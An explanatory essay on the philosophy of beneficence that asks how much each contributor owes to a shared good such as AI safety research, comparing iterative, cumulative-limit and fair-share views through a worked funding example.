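# How Much Each Contributor Should Give to a Shared Good Such as AI Safety Research

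## The question and a worked case

AI safety research is work on preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. Much of its output, such as a published method for finding out what a model can do or a free program that runs the tests, helps people who didn't pay for it as much as people who did. Somebody still has to pay, and how much each person should pay is a question about beneficence, which means helping others because they need it rather than to repay a debt or repair a harm. Philosophers have argued over this question since the early 1970s, mostly with famine relief in mind, and they disagree most about when a person has done enough. Some say the duty stops once a person's sacrifices for others add up to a certain total. Others say it stops once the person has paid a fair share of the cost. Still others say it continues as long as people need help and giving a little more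 requires little sacrifice.

Beneficence concerns people who did not cause a problem but could help with it. A company that builds a dangerous model may have a different kind of duty to do safety work, because it created the danger. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) warns that talk of a common good can blur the responsibility of leading developers and states.

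### Why safety research is largely a public good

Economists usually call a good public if one person's use does not diminish it and nobody can keep non-payers from benefiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry illustrates the first feature with a Bruckner symphony, which Bob can enjoy no less when Sally enjoys it too, and the second with a streetlight, which Bob pays for but which also benefits his neighbour Sally. The entry counts the idea of a steam engine as a public good, but not any particular steam engine, since its owner can lock it up and one person's use gets in the way of another's.

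Safety research has a similar split between outputs that can be shared and inputs that are scarce. Blomquist and colleagues point out that people can share open-source testing tools and safety protocols widely without reducing their value. They add that advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, tend to spread through the field even where intellectual property rules delay them. But computing power, funding and specialist researchers are scarce, and whoever holds them can refuse to share. An hour that a researcher spends on one project can't be spent on another. A contributor therefore gives up private resources to produce results that become public only if somebody publishes them.

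AI safety research often isn't shared. A laboratory can withhold a finding, and a government may keep a testing tool secret to stay ahead of rivals, even where sharing it would make AI safer for everyone. Some safety work, such as improving reliability, also makes models more capable, which gives its owner a further reason to withhold it. Economists call a tool or journal that charges for access a club good, because one more subscriber takes nothing from the others but people who don't pay can't use it.

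Whether a good is public also depends on the group. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gives the example of a parade, which is a public good for people who live in tall buildings along the route but a private good for people who have to buy a seat in the stands. Similarly, a testing tool that a few laboratories share only among themselves is a public good for those laboratories but not for anyone else.

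### Why too few people pay

Suppose that Bob and Sally would each value a radio station at 100, and that it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one of them pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both stay at zero. Sally therefore does better by not paying, whatever Bob does. She gets 100 instead of 25 if he pays, and zero instead of a loss of 50 if he doesn't. The same is true for Bob, so neither pays and the station is never set up, even though both would have gained by splitting the cost.

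That is a small example of the free rider problem, in which people enjoy a shared good while leaving others to provide it. Garrett Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three conditions that tend to produce the problem in larger groups: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others give, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. Cullity finds the problem implicit in Thomas Hobbes's 1651 account of the authority of the state and explicit in David Hume's work. Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

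Olson generalized this, arguing that rational, self-interested people will not contribute to a common goal, even if they all agree on it, unless their group is quite small or someone forces them to contribute or rewards them separately for it. His best evidence is that states rely on taxes. No major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite appeals to patriotism.

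The prediction that nobody will pay is too strong, because real people are not purely self-interested. Cullity notes that most people want others to think well of them, and want to think well of themselves, which moves some of them to contribute. But in experiments this motive weakens as groups grow, and people also hate being the sucker who pays while others don't, which discourages them from contributing. The good will probably get some money, but not enough. Blomquist and colleagues expect the same of AI safety, because a firm bears the cost of its precautions but cannot capture most of the benefit. They argue from incentives, citing climate change and vaccine supply as parallels, and do not measure the shortfall.

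Olson allows that a moral code could also get people to contribute, but only if those who held back feel guilty and those who contributed do not. For that to happen, people need some idea of what counts as contributing enough.

### From one rescue to many

The modern debate about how much giving is enough starts with the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer wrote it in November 1971, when about nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food and shelter. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million.

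Singer's argument begins with a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it. The man ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy, because muddy clothes hardly matter next to a death. Singer draws from such cases the general principle that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. He also offers a milder version, which requires them to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Neither version makes an exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help, since the man at the pond is just as obligated to act when others are standing by.

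One rescue costs little, but repeated rescues add up. If each one ruins $50 worth of clothes and there is always another child to save, a hundred rescues cost $5,000 and four hundred cost $20,000. Under the stronger principle, which Singer thinks is right, people should keep giving until a further gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. That would bring them close to the refugees' circumstances.

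This result follows even from a weaker principle than Singer's. *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (Cullity 2009) shows that it still holds if people may give their own interests much more weight than anyone else's. As long as they must save a life when the sacrifice is trivial, and there are enough lives to save, the trivial sacrifices add up to a very large one. It remains to be settled whether earlier rescues count for anything when someone must decide about the next one.

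Giving to a testing fund is quite different from saving a child from a pond. The donor pays for a small part of a reduction in risk instead of rescuing a child he can see. He is also among the people the testing protects. But anyone who accepts even a modest duty to support such work faces the same problem of repetition, because the fund will need money again next year, and so will every other good cause.

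### Three answers to "how much?"

On the **iterative approach**, a person judges each new chance to help only by the sacrifice it requires, regardless of what he or she has already given. Koltonski's *But I've Got My Own Life to Live* describes this as a queue, in which a person must sacrifice as much to save what Cullity calls "the thousand-and-first person" as to save the first. Earlier gifts are not in themselves a reason to stop, but they can matter indirectly, because someone who has given away most of a salary will feel the loss of another $50 much more. The duty ends only when nobody is left to help or when the next sacrifice is large enough on its own to excuse a refusal.

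A **cumulative limit** is a ceiling on the total sacrifice that beneficence can require of a person. Philosophers also call it an aggregate limit, or speak of the aggregative approach. Someone who has reached the ceiling may refuse the next request, even if it is for $50 they would hardly miss. Cullity, who defends a view of this kind, imagines a person who meets people in mortal danger everywhere. He finds it more plausible that this person may save lives in the mornings and have their own life in the afternoons.

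A **fair share** is the part of a common burden that a person would bear if everyone who should contribute did. Liam Murphy, the idea's best-known defender, holds that beneficence may not demand more of a person because others fail to do their part. He calls this rule the compliance condition. It reflects a familiar complaint, which *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes from Murphy: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share."

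Singer had already considered a simple form of the idea. If everyone in circumstances like his gave £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund, there would be enough for the refugees. He has no reason to give more than anyone else in the same circumstances, so he need only give £5. Singer accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. He says it follows only that he would owe no more than £5 *if* everyone else gave £5, and everyone else will not. Philosophers call it partial compliance when some of those who should contribute do not. Singer and Murphy disagree mainly about whether partial compliance changes what the others owe.

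In a review of Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Jeffrey Brand-Ballard reports that Cullity treats fair-share views as one category of aggregative approach. The grouping makes sense because, under either a limit or a fair share, a person can answer a request by pointing to what he or she has already given. On the iterative approach, that answer never works. Still, a limit and a fair share can give the same person different answers at the same time. To apply a limit, a person adds up his or her own sacrifices and doesn't need to know how many others are giving. To work out a fair share, a person needs to know how much the group's task requires and how many people ought to contribute, but doesn't count what he or she gave to other causes.

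### The worked case

A hypothetical fund builds tools for testing AI models and publishes them for free. It needs $10 million a year, and 10,000 people who each earn $100,000 could pay for it. An equal share is therefore $1,000, or 1% of income. The rule that splits a total cost among contributors is called the division key. Because everyone here has the same income, equal payments and payments in proportion to income come to the same amount.

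Only 4,000 of them give, while the other 6,000 use the tools and pay nothing. At $1,000 each, the 4,000 raise $4 million, which leaves the fund $6 million short. To close the gap, each of them would have to pay $2,500 in all. Philosophers call paying the extra $1,500 "taking up the slack," which means giving more than one's fair share because others gave less than theirs.

Ruth, one of the 4,000, accepts a cumulative limit of $5,000 a year on her giving to all good causes. The figure is only meant to make the sums definite, and nothing so far justifies it over $2,000 or $20,000. She has already given $4,200 to other causes this year, so she has $800 left under her limit when the fund's appeal arrives.

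| Ruth's payment to the fund | How she reaches it | Her giving for the year |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | $5,000 limit, less $4,200 already given | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | $10 million split among all 10,000 | $5,200 |
| $2,500 | $10 million split among the 4,000 who give | $6,700 |

The limit produces the smallest figure only because Ruth gave $4,200 elsewhere. If she had given $1,000 elsewhere, she would have $4,000 left under the limit, which is more than either of the other two sums.

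The $2,500 is not simply the amount the iterative approach would require of her. If the other 3,999 givers also pay $2,500, the fund has all it needs, and on any of the three views Ruth owes it nothing further this year. If they stay at $1,000, the fund is still about $6 million short whatever she does. Someone who judges each gift on its own cost would then have no reason to stop at $2,500 in particular, provided that more money would still buy useful testing.

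## The case for and against a limit on total giving

Ruth's earlier gifts of $4,200 lower what she owes the testing fund only if past sacrifices can excuse a person from making the next one. Most people assume they can, but it is hard to explain why. Cullity gives some of the best arguments against this assumption, though he ends up defending a limit on total giving.

### Why past giving might not count

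Suppose a man is dying and a stranger who has already helped other people could easily save him. Her reason to save him is that he needs help, not that saving him would add to the total good she has done. To justify refusing, she has to point to something that weighs against his need. In a passage that Koltonski quotes, Cullity finds it hard to see how her help to others could do that. The man needs her just as much as he would if she had never helped anyone. The cost of saving him does weigh against his need, but letting him die would not recover the money she spent on earlier rescues.

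Cullity uses the name Extreme Demand for what the iterative approach requires of people who could give to aid agencies or to comparably important causes. The agencies will not run out of lives to save any time soon, and giving up a cinema ticket or a dinner out is never a large enough sacrifice to excuse letting someone die, so people would have to give up nearly all such things. Cullity concludes that they would have practically no time or money left for their own fulfilment.

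The Extreme Demand is still less extreme than the most demanding kind of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan's summary of that view, on which people must make their largest possible contribution to the overall good "no matter what the sacrifice to themselves." The Extreme Demand allows someone to refuse to lose both legs to save one stranger. It is severe only because it applies repeatedly, so rejecting consequentialism is not enough to avoid it.

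Sin (2010), in *Trivial Sacrifices, Great Demands*, reaches a similar result. Sin argues that it is wrong for affluent people not to save the starving when they can do so easily, and that it is also wrong for them to stop making these easy rescues. They must therefore go on making trivial sacrifices until they have none left to make. Sin expects common sense to resist this conclusion, but thinks we have to accept it because the two premises are harder to refute. But anyone who believes in a cumulative limit already denies the second premise. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for that premise, mainly that the next person's need is no smaller than the previous person's.

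In *Beneficence*, Semrau and Forcehimes defend the same side by attacking the alternatives. They grant that it is appealing to let what people have already done, or will do later, reduce what morality can demand of them, but they argue that several recent attempts to justify this all fail.

### What the far future adds

Most of this debate concerns famine and disease. People who give to AI safety often care at least as much about preventing a catastrophe that would cut off humanity's future, which changes the calculation. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen starts from an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at any time, at least 10^16 people could still live on it. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^16 × 10^-8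 = 100 million lives in expectation.

That sum relies on total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare and so counts people who are never born as a loss. Mogensen argues that other theories also give the far future overwhelming weight, for different reasons. If we rank outcomes by average welfare instead, a slight improvement in the lives of a trillion future people can outweigh a large improvement for a thousand people now. If creating happy people isn't good but creating miserable ones is bad, the priority is to prevent lives of suffering.

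A popular way to moderate beneficence is to let people give their own interests extra weight. In Mogensen's version, an act is a duty only if it maximizes

*own welfare + (everyone else's total welfare ÷ k)*

where k is how many times more a person may count their own welfare than a stranger's. Now suppose someone could reduce the risk of extinction by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point by dying. They would have to do it unless k was above 100 million. But with k at 100 million, they would have no duty to accept even a two-in-a-million risk of death to save 100 strangers for certain. No value of k gives sensible answers in both cases. If humanity might spread to the stars, k would have to be far larger still.

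A cumulative limit is not a weight, so these numbers don't undermine it in the same way. Ruth's ceiling stays at $5,000 however much good her next $50 would do. This is uncomfortable, because she could keep that $50 even if giving it would save thousands of lives in expectation. Someone who finds that unacceptable could let the ceiling rise with the stakes, but then the size of the future would push it up again. Mogensen sets aside whether anyone can be confident enough of affecting the distant future for this to matter in practice, which is a very important question for a donor to a testing fund.

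Mogensen has a second argument, aimed at people who blame the state of the world for how much morality demands. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, for instance, calls the current state of the world "a constant emergency situation." If she is right, beneficence would ask much less of people in better times. Mogensen replies with a model of economic growth that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. Every generation in the model is the same size, and everyone in a generation is equally rich, so nobody faces a poverty emergency. Each generation only has to decide what share of its output to save for later ones. To maximize welfare over time, that share should be roughly

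*(r − δ) ÷ (η × r)*

where r is the return on savings, δ is the chance in each period that humanity dies out, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With r at 4%, δ at 0.1% and η at 1, the answer is 97.5%. People would have to live on a fortieth of what they produced, in a world with no emergency at all.

The model is very crude, and some economists object that the required saving rate falls substantially once the model allows for productivity growth from other sources. But a more realistic version by the economist James Mirrlees still required saving up to half of net income. Limiting each generation to its fair share wouldn't lower the burden either, because the model already assumes that every generation does its part. If later generations were going to squander the savings, there would be less reason to save. In famine relief, by contrast, each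 person's burden is heavy largely because others don't give.

### Cullity's argument from what makes a life worth saving

Most people would answer all this by insisting that they have their own lives to live. Cullity agrees, but doesn't think it is enough to say so. He tries to show that anyone who accepts the Extreme Demand has to give up the judgements that led to it. The argument goes like this:

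1. People have duties to help each other with much more than survival. If I could easily pass on some information that would reunite you with a dear friend, and I can't be bothered, I do something wrong. It is a smaller wrong than letting you drown, but of the same kind.
2. Friendships, projects and enjoyments are also a large part of why it is good for a drowning man to survive. A rescuer who acts for his benefit acts partly for the sake of these things.
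3. Nobody can have a duty to help someone get a thing just because they want or would benefit from it, if it would be wrong for them to have it. A warm coat would be good for you if you are cold, but I have no duty to hand you a coat that belongs to somebody else.
4. So if people do have these duties to help, it can't be wrong to pursue friendships and projects. And if it isn't wrong for the people we help, it isn't wrong for us.
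5. The Extreme Demand implies that it *is* wrong, because nearly all the time and money that goes into a friendship or a project could go into saving lives. Anyone who accepts the demand must therefore reject the duties to help that Cullity started from, including the duty to rescue the drowning man for the sake of the life he would go on to live.

Cullity concludes that people should add up the sacrifices involved in helping instead of judging each one separately. They may refuse to help once the total sacrifice is so large that others could have a duty to help them avoid it. If I would have a duty to help you keep a friendship, you don't have to give it up to help strangers. In *Requirement*, a chapter of his 2004 book, Cullity describes this view as "not puritanical" but still demanding, because some personal spending remains indefensible.

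One objection is that learning the violin is nothing like wearing a stolen coat. If it is wrong at all, it is wrong only because people are dying in the meantime. Cullity replies that others have no duty to help with a pursuit that is wrong in the actual circumstances, even if it is not wrong in itself. His example is someone who wants to break a serious promise because keeping it would be uncomfortable. Comfort is not wrong in itself, but seeking it here would be, so nobody has a duty to help this person get it.

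Brand-Ballard has a better objection. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river and I could easily fish it out. You own some of the diamonds but stole most of them, and I can only retrieve the whole bag. I probably shouldn't retrieve it. Your interest in your own diamonds is still a reason to retrieve the bag, but the theft is a stronger reason not to. Philosophers call your interest a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it has real weight but can be outweighed.

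The same reasoning applies to a drowning man who has given far less to charity than the Extreme Demand requires. His friendships and projects still count in favour of saving him. His failure to give might count against it, but letting him drown won't get any more money to the poor, so nothing outweighs the case for rescue. Brand-Ballard thinks his stinginess could matter only if the rescuer had to choose between him and someone more generous. In that case, the rescuer should save the more generous person first.

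In his 2009 paper, Cullity retracts the book's claim that interests in having what it would be wrong to have don't count at all. He now says that the cold person's need for the coat is still a reason to hand it over, but that it can't support a duty to do so. It isn't clear that this is enough to answer Brand-Ballard. The coat's owner has a claim that weighs directly against giving the coat away, but nobody has a comparable claim against pulling the man out of the river.

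Cullity's argument is stronger for small favours. The subway fare I might lend to someone on the way to a music audition could go towards saving a life instead, so someone who accepts the Extreme Demand may have to deny that I should lend it. Koltonski is willing to deny this. He thinks everyday favours look like obvious duties only because we can't see the people who are dying, so we mistake a long series of emergencies for ordinary life.

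Koltonski also gives a counterexample to the rule that nobody can have a duty to help a person get what it would be wrong for them to have. You are about to ruin your suit by wading in after a drowning child. As things stand, it would be wrong of you to keep the suit clean. But if I can easily save the child myself, doing so lets you keep the suit clean, and your wish to keep it clean can be part of my reason for stepping in. In the same way, people's interest in living their own lives could give others a duty to reduce poverty, so that living those lives would no longer be wrong.

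On this view, people have a right to their own lives but have to give them up anyway. Koltonski imagines a 20-year-old who suddenly becomes the only carer for a disabled sibling. In a country with good public services, the carer can stay in education and still make sure that the sibling gets proper care. In a country with hardly any public services, the carer may have to drop out and take a dull job to pay for that care. The duty is real in both countries, but the second society wrongs the carer by leaving them so much of it. Koltonski thinks affluent people are wronged in a similar way, insofar as institutions are responsible for poverty. This position is coherent, but it fits poverty better than it fits Mogensen's model, where the demands are extreme and no institution has failed.

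Cullity admits that he hasn't proved the everyday duties are real, and someone could still produce an argument for abandoning them. But he has made the Extreme Demand harder to accept, because anyone who holds it has to reject many familiar duties as well as add many new ones.

He also accepts that morality can require very large sacrifices. Parents can't abandon their children because looking after them has become too burdensome, and people can't break a promise because keeping it has. They also can't sit out a justified war of self-defence just because fighting would interfere with their plans. He argues against the claim that many small duties to help can add up to an extreme one.

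That includes small duties to contribute to shared projects. Ruth benefits from the testing tools herself, so she might owe the fund something as a matter of cooperation as well as beneficence. Cullity thinks such duties depend on how important the project is and how much it relies on contributions of that type, even if one person's payment makes no perceptible difference. But contributing to every worthwhile project would take up a whole life. People set up many of these projects to protect their ability to live good lives, so Cullity argues that it can't be wrong for them to live those lives. He concludes that there is also a limit to how much people must give up for all these projects combined.

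### Small burdens that add up

A more direct way to defend a limit is to deny that only the cost of the next rescue matters. On this view, sometimes called aggregationism, when someone has many chances to help, each at little cost, the large combined cost of taking them all can affect what they may do about each one.

A film star, for example, should probably stop for a fan who wants a photograph, since it takes ten seconds and means a lot to the fan. But if thousands of fans ask, she could spend the rest of her life posing, and she may obviously turn some down. Similarly, a man's neighbours and colleagues might keep offering him cake. No single slice will harm him, and refusing one is a little rude, but eating every slice for years could ruin his health. If he could only consider each slice on its own, he would never have a good enough reason to refuse.

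The examples show that a total can justify a refusal even when no single item in it could. But nobody's life depends on getting a photograph, so we need a harder case to test whether this remains true when lives are at stake.

Timmerman describes such a case in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*. Hackers have broken into Unlucky Lisa's bank account and are taking $200 every five minutes until she turns up at the bank in person. The bank is just across the street, but on the way there are hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Pulling a child out takes her about five minutes and so costs her $200. In an hour she can save 12 children, at a cost of $2,400. Once she goes into the bank, all the children she hasn't reached will drown. This happens every day for the rest of her life.

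Under Singer's principle, Lisa must keep saving children each day until she has little more left than she needs for a healthy life. She would lose her house, car and books, and she could never rebuild, because she would face the same choice the next day. Timmerman thinks that at least once in the next 80 years she may stop early enough to afford an evening at the theatre. One permissible evening is enough to refute the principle, because it makes no exceptions for comparatively trivial goods. Timmerman thinks people who hear about Singer's pond assume that such emergencies almost never happen, so they agree that they must save that child but not that they must spend their lives saving others.

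Singer distrusts intuitions about particular cases and could reject this one. Timmerman replies that Singer uses the pond to show readers what they already believe, and Lisa's case can do the same. If intuitions about Lisa are worthless, so are intuitions about the pond. That seems a little too quick, because someone could have good reasons to trust one and not the other. But Koltonski's explanation, that we overlook emergencies because they are out of sight, doesn't work here, since Lisa can see the children.

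Not everyone will share Timmerman's intuition. Koltonski finds it far from clear that the rescuer in Cullity's example, who saves lives in the mornings, may spend the afternoons learning the violin. Even if Timmerman is right, one evening at the theatre is far less than Ruth wants. She earns $100,000 and proposes to stop giving at $5,000. Timmerman is inclined to think that Lisa must save a great many children, and that people in rich countries should give as much as she would have to. His example supports a limit, but possibly a very high one.

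None of this yet explains how earlier rescues can matter if the next person needs help just as much. The philosopher Theron Pummer offers an explanation in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), which distinguishes reasons that can make an act a duty from reasons that merely permit people not to do it. Someone's need is a reason of the first kind, and it doesn't get weaker because the rescuer has already saved others. The rescuer's sacrifice is a reason of the second kind. It doesn't make the rescue any less worth doing, but it can stop it from being a duty, and it gets stronger as the sacrifices a person can expect to make over a lifetime add up. So Ruth can say that it would be good to help the next person but that she has already done what she had to, without implying that this person matters less.

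Pummer counts both money and the burden of always being on the lookout for people to help as costs. But not every commitment excuses people from giving. A parent's medical bills can justify giving less to charity, but membership of a pickleball club that someone chose to join can't.

In a review of the book, Muñoz asks why harm to oneself should have the odd effect of cancelling a duty without making the act any less worth doing. Muñoz would base permissions on rights instead, so that people may keep both kidneys because the kidneys belong to them. If that is right, it is harder to see why a running total of past giving should matter, since Ruth owns her first $50 just as fully as her hundredth $50. Defenders of a limit therefore depend heavily on the claim that harm to the giver itself gives permission to stop.

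### Separate people, "why not one more?" and the cut-off

Critics worry that a running total ignores the fact that the people Ruth could help are separate individuals. Brand-Ballard reports that Cullity initially found this objection convincing. If I ask how much I should do for everyone I could help as a group, I treat the group like one needy person who has already had a lot from me. But the person who needs help now has had nothing. If a woman were drowning, it would be strange to tell her that I had already done enough for other people in her position.

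A limit on total giving adds up the cost to the giver, and all of that cost falls on one person. Ruth can therefore count everything she has given without making the strange assumption that the people who received it are the same person. Cullity's own solution is similar. People may adopt a general policy of helping that leaves room for their own lives, and they can defend that policy without citing what they did for others as a reason not to help the next person.

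"Why not one more?" is harder to dismiss. Whatever Ruth has given, another $50 would hardly affect her and might do someone a lot of good. The question is persuasive partly because we picture people in a queue, with Ruth having to justify herself to whoever is next. But usually thousands of people need help at the same time, and "the next person" is just whichever of them she would have helped if she had kept giving. The film star doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the 501st fan. She only needs to be allowed not to pose for every fan, which means that some fan will go without a photograph.

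This works less well when there really is a next person. If a child is drowning in front of Ruth on the day she reaches her ceiling, it is hard to believe that she is allowed to walk on to save $50. Defenders of a limit could make an exception for emergencies that a person meets face to face. But Cullity and Timmerman both reject the idea that distance matters morally in itself, so neither could easily accept this exception. Defenders could also set the ceiling so high that ordinary people hardly ever reach it. Or they could accept that Ruth is allowed to walk on, which very few people will find believable.

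"Why not one more?" can also be a request to justify the exact figure, such as why the limit is $5,000 and not $5,050. Critics say that any limit must be arbitrary, because nothing important changes between one cheap rescue and the next. But many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. There is such a thing as too much cake, even if the person eating it can't say which slice would be one too many. Cullity also gives a principle for roughly where to stop, though it doesn't produce an exact number.

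The Extreme Demand has the same problem. It excuses people from any single sacrifice that is large enough, so somebody has to decide how large that is. If losing a finger is too much to ask to save a stranger's life, what about losing a fingertip, or a month's salary? Only Singer's stronger principle largely avoids this problem. Anyone who finds that principle too demanding has to limit either each sacrifice or the total, and where to set the limit is a separate question.

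### The limit as a formula

With a cumulative limit, the amount a person still owes is

*the smaller of N and (L − G)*

where N is the remaining need, L is the limit, and G is everything the person has already given. If G is larger than L, the person owes nothing.

When the testing fund writes to Ruth, the other 3,999 donors have each given $1,000, so it still needs $6,001,000. That is far more than the $800 she has left under her limit, so she owes at most $800. If the fund were only $300 short, she would owe it at most $300. If she had already given $5,000 to other causes, she would owe it nothing, however badly it needed the money.

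The formula doesn't determine which cause should get the $800. She might owe it to the fund or to a malaria charity, or she might be free to split it. There will always be other good causes, so if N covers all of them, it will almost never be the smaller number. In practice, her duty depends on the limit and on what she has already given.

G also measures what Ruth gave up, regardless of what her giving achieved. If her $4,200 went to a charity that wasted it, she has made the same sacrifice as someone whose $4,200 saved a life, and she has the same $800 left. This follows from the reasons for having a limit, which are about protecting the giver's own life. But it would let people use up their whole duty on causes that do very little good. Preventing that requires a separate rule about choosing causes sensibly.

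It also matters whether the limit applies to a year or a lifetime. Ruth's limit starts again every January, while Pummer is interested in costs over a lifetime. Giving $5,000 a year for 40 years comes to $200,000. Suppose someone sells a company at 30 and gives away $200,000 that year. She would never owe anything again under a lifetime limit of $200,000, but she could owe another $5,000 a few months later under an annual limit of $5,000.

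The formula also doesn't guarantee that the fund will get what it needs. If each of the 10,000 people who could pay had $800 left under their limit and gave all of it, the fund would receive $8 million, which is $2 million less than it needs.

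## The case for giving a fair share

A fair share avoids that kind of shortfall, at least if everyone pays, because it is calculated from the cost of the task. Two different arguments support it. One is that beneficence is a shared task, so each person is responsible for only part of it. The other is that people who benefit from a joint effort owe something to those who keep it going.

### Murphy's compliance condition

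The idea of a shared job comes mainly from Murphy (2000), whose book *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* is about what people owe when others aren't doing what they should. The book argues against a demanding principle much like Singer's stronger one. The burden on each person might be fairly light if everyone well off followed that principle, but if only a few do, they have to do their own part and as much of everyone else's as would do any good.

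Murphy thinks a principle of beneficence shouldn't work like this. Schroeder (2013), in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, quotes his compliance condition, which applies to principles that give everyone the same aim. Such a principle should not demand more of a person as she comes to expect less compliance from others. What it demands of her under partial compliance should be no more than it would demand if everyone complied "from now on," with the rest of her situation unchanged. As an inequality:

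*sacrifice required under partial compliance ≤ sacrifice required under full compliance*

This sets a maximum, so a person can owe less than she would if everyone complied. The words "from now on" mean that the maximum can rise because people failed to pay in the past. Suppose the fund has to make up this year's $6 million gap next year, on top of its usual $10 million. If everyone complied from then on, each of the 10,000 would pay $1,600, so Ruth's share would go up by $600 because others hadn't paid the year before.

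Under Murphy's principle, people must do as much good as they can, but need never end up worse off than they would be if everyone complied from now on. DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, breaks this into three steps. A person imagines a world where everyone does what beneficence requires, estimates how well off she would be in it, and does the most good she can in the actual world without falling below that level.

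This measures how well off she ends up, not how much she pays, which gives strange results for public goods. Suppose fully funded testing would be worth $1,500 a year to Ruth, and the smaller programme that the other 3,999 donors pay for is worth $600 to her. If everyone paid, she would be $500 better off than with no testing at all. As things are, she is $600 better off before giving anything, so she can give only $100 before falling below $500. If the smaller programme were worth $400 to her, she would owe nothing.

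Schroeder describes the general problem that anyone who would be better off in a world of full compliance would have no duty to help in this one, even by throwing a life preserver to a drowning child. Murphy acknowledges this consequence and tries to soften it. The problem is especially awkward for public goods, because the people who could pay for them also lose out when others don't pay. On its simplest reading, the inequality avoids the problem by comparing only what people give up, and Ruth's $1,000 share depends on that reading.

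### Why Murphy objects to unfairness and not to the size of the burden

Murphy argues that the usual complaint about demanding principles, that they require too much, is "little more than an affirmation of the status quo." He also thinks that any familiar moral theory can become extremely demanding in bad enough circumstances, and DiGiovanni reports two of his examples. An American parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take the best-paid job available and spend the wages on treatment. If a murderous regime orders someone to cooperate, that person may have to flee or die, even though morality only requires them not to take part. Few people conclude from these cases that parents may abandon their children or that collaborating is fine.

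The comparison with parents shows that a heavy burden isn't enough on its own to refute a principle. It isn't decisive, though, because parents have a special responsibility for their own child, and someone could accept a crushing burden for that reason but not for strangers.

Murphy objects to how the burden is distributed. Suppose Ruth has a colleague on the same salary who gives nothing. If Ruth has to pay $2,500 instead of $1,000, that is only because her colleague and 5,999 other people haven't paid. Cullity objected instead that the Extreme Demand leaves people no room for their own lives. Murphy's principle protects people from having to do other people's share, but not from a heavy burden that everyone carries.

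### In what sense it is unfair

Murphy is reluctant to say that demanding principles are unfair in the ordinary sense. Unfairness usually means treating some people worse than others, and a principle that requires people to make up for what others fail to give applies to everyone, including those who have given nothing. In his book he says only that calling such principles unfair is "defensible," because his objection has a lot in common with objections about fairness.

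Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, thinks Murphy concedes too much. In his example, a prisoner named Jake agrees to do a month of extra work for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden says Jake must work another month before he gets them. When Jake complains, the warden replies that he is treating every other prisoner the same way. But breaking an agreement is unfair even if the warden does it to everyone. Horton argues that a similar rule applies to common tasks, whose burden should fall equitably on everyone who *should* contribute, not only on those who do. A principle that makes willing givers cover what others fail to give breaks that rule, even if it applies to everyone.

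This dispute about a word affects how strong the objection is. Murphy treats the compliance condition as absolute. If two passers-by find two drowning children and one walks away, the condition allows the other to leave after a single rescue. But considerations of fairness usually vary in strength and can be outweighed. Horton therefore says that a second easy rescue is only slightly unfair to the rescuer, and that the child's life matters more. If the extra burden were very great, the unfairness could be a good enough reason to refuse.

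On Horton's version, Ruth has a stronger complaint about paying an extra $1,500 than an extra $15, but either complaint could fail if the money would do enough good. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) points out that the people who need help also have a complaint when others fail to give.

Horton's argument depends on there being a common task to divide. If each person instead has a separate duty to whoever needs help, there are no shares, and asking Ruth for more doesn't break any rule about dividing them.

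### Duties that belong to a group

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gives an example in which the task does seem to be shared. In Schroeder's account, twenty people live on a desert island, ten with plenty of food and ten with very little. Eight of the rich islanders each feed one poor islander, which leaves the other two poor islanders close to starvation. Cohen says that these two should blame the two rich islanders who gave nothing, not the eight who gave, even if the eight still have food to spare.

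Schroeder agrees that beneficence can be a group's duty, but thinks Cohen and Murphy divide it too neatly into individual shares. Alice, Bob and Carol play in a piano trio, which agrees to paint David's house in return for rehearsing there. Alice falls ill, and David comes home to a house that is two-thirds painted. He won't be satisfied to hear that Bob and Carol have each done their third. Alice may have let the trio down, but the trio still owes David a painted house.

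A group with a duty therefore needs a plan for carrying it out, and a back-up plan in case some members don't do their part. Schroeder argues that the group has to choose these plans through some real process, such as a debate and a vote, because nobody can work them out from what each member thinks. Suppose three donors agree that somebody must close the testing fund's gap. One wants a levy on AI companies, another wants current donors to pay more, and the third wants to put pressure on the people who haven't paid. Two of the three reject each proposal, so the group has no plan until they resolve their disagreement.

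This lets Schroeder treat ponds and famines differently. When one passer-by walks away from the pond, the only reasonable back-up plan is for the other to save both children, so she must do that. A famine leaves many reasonable back-up plans, such as taxes, incentives or larger gifts from people who already give. If society hasn't chosen one, nobody has a duty to give away most of their income, since some of these plans wouldn't require it. But each person who has done their part is still "a party to a moral failure" and should vote, lobby or protest to get the group organized.

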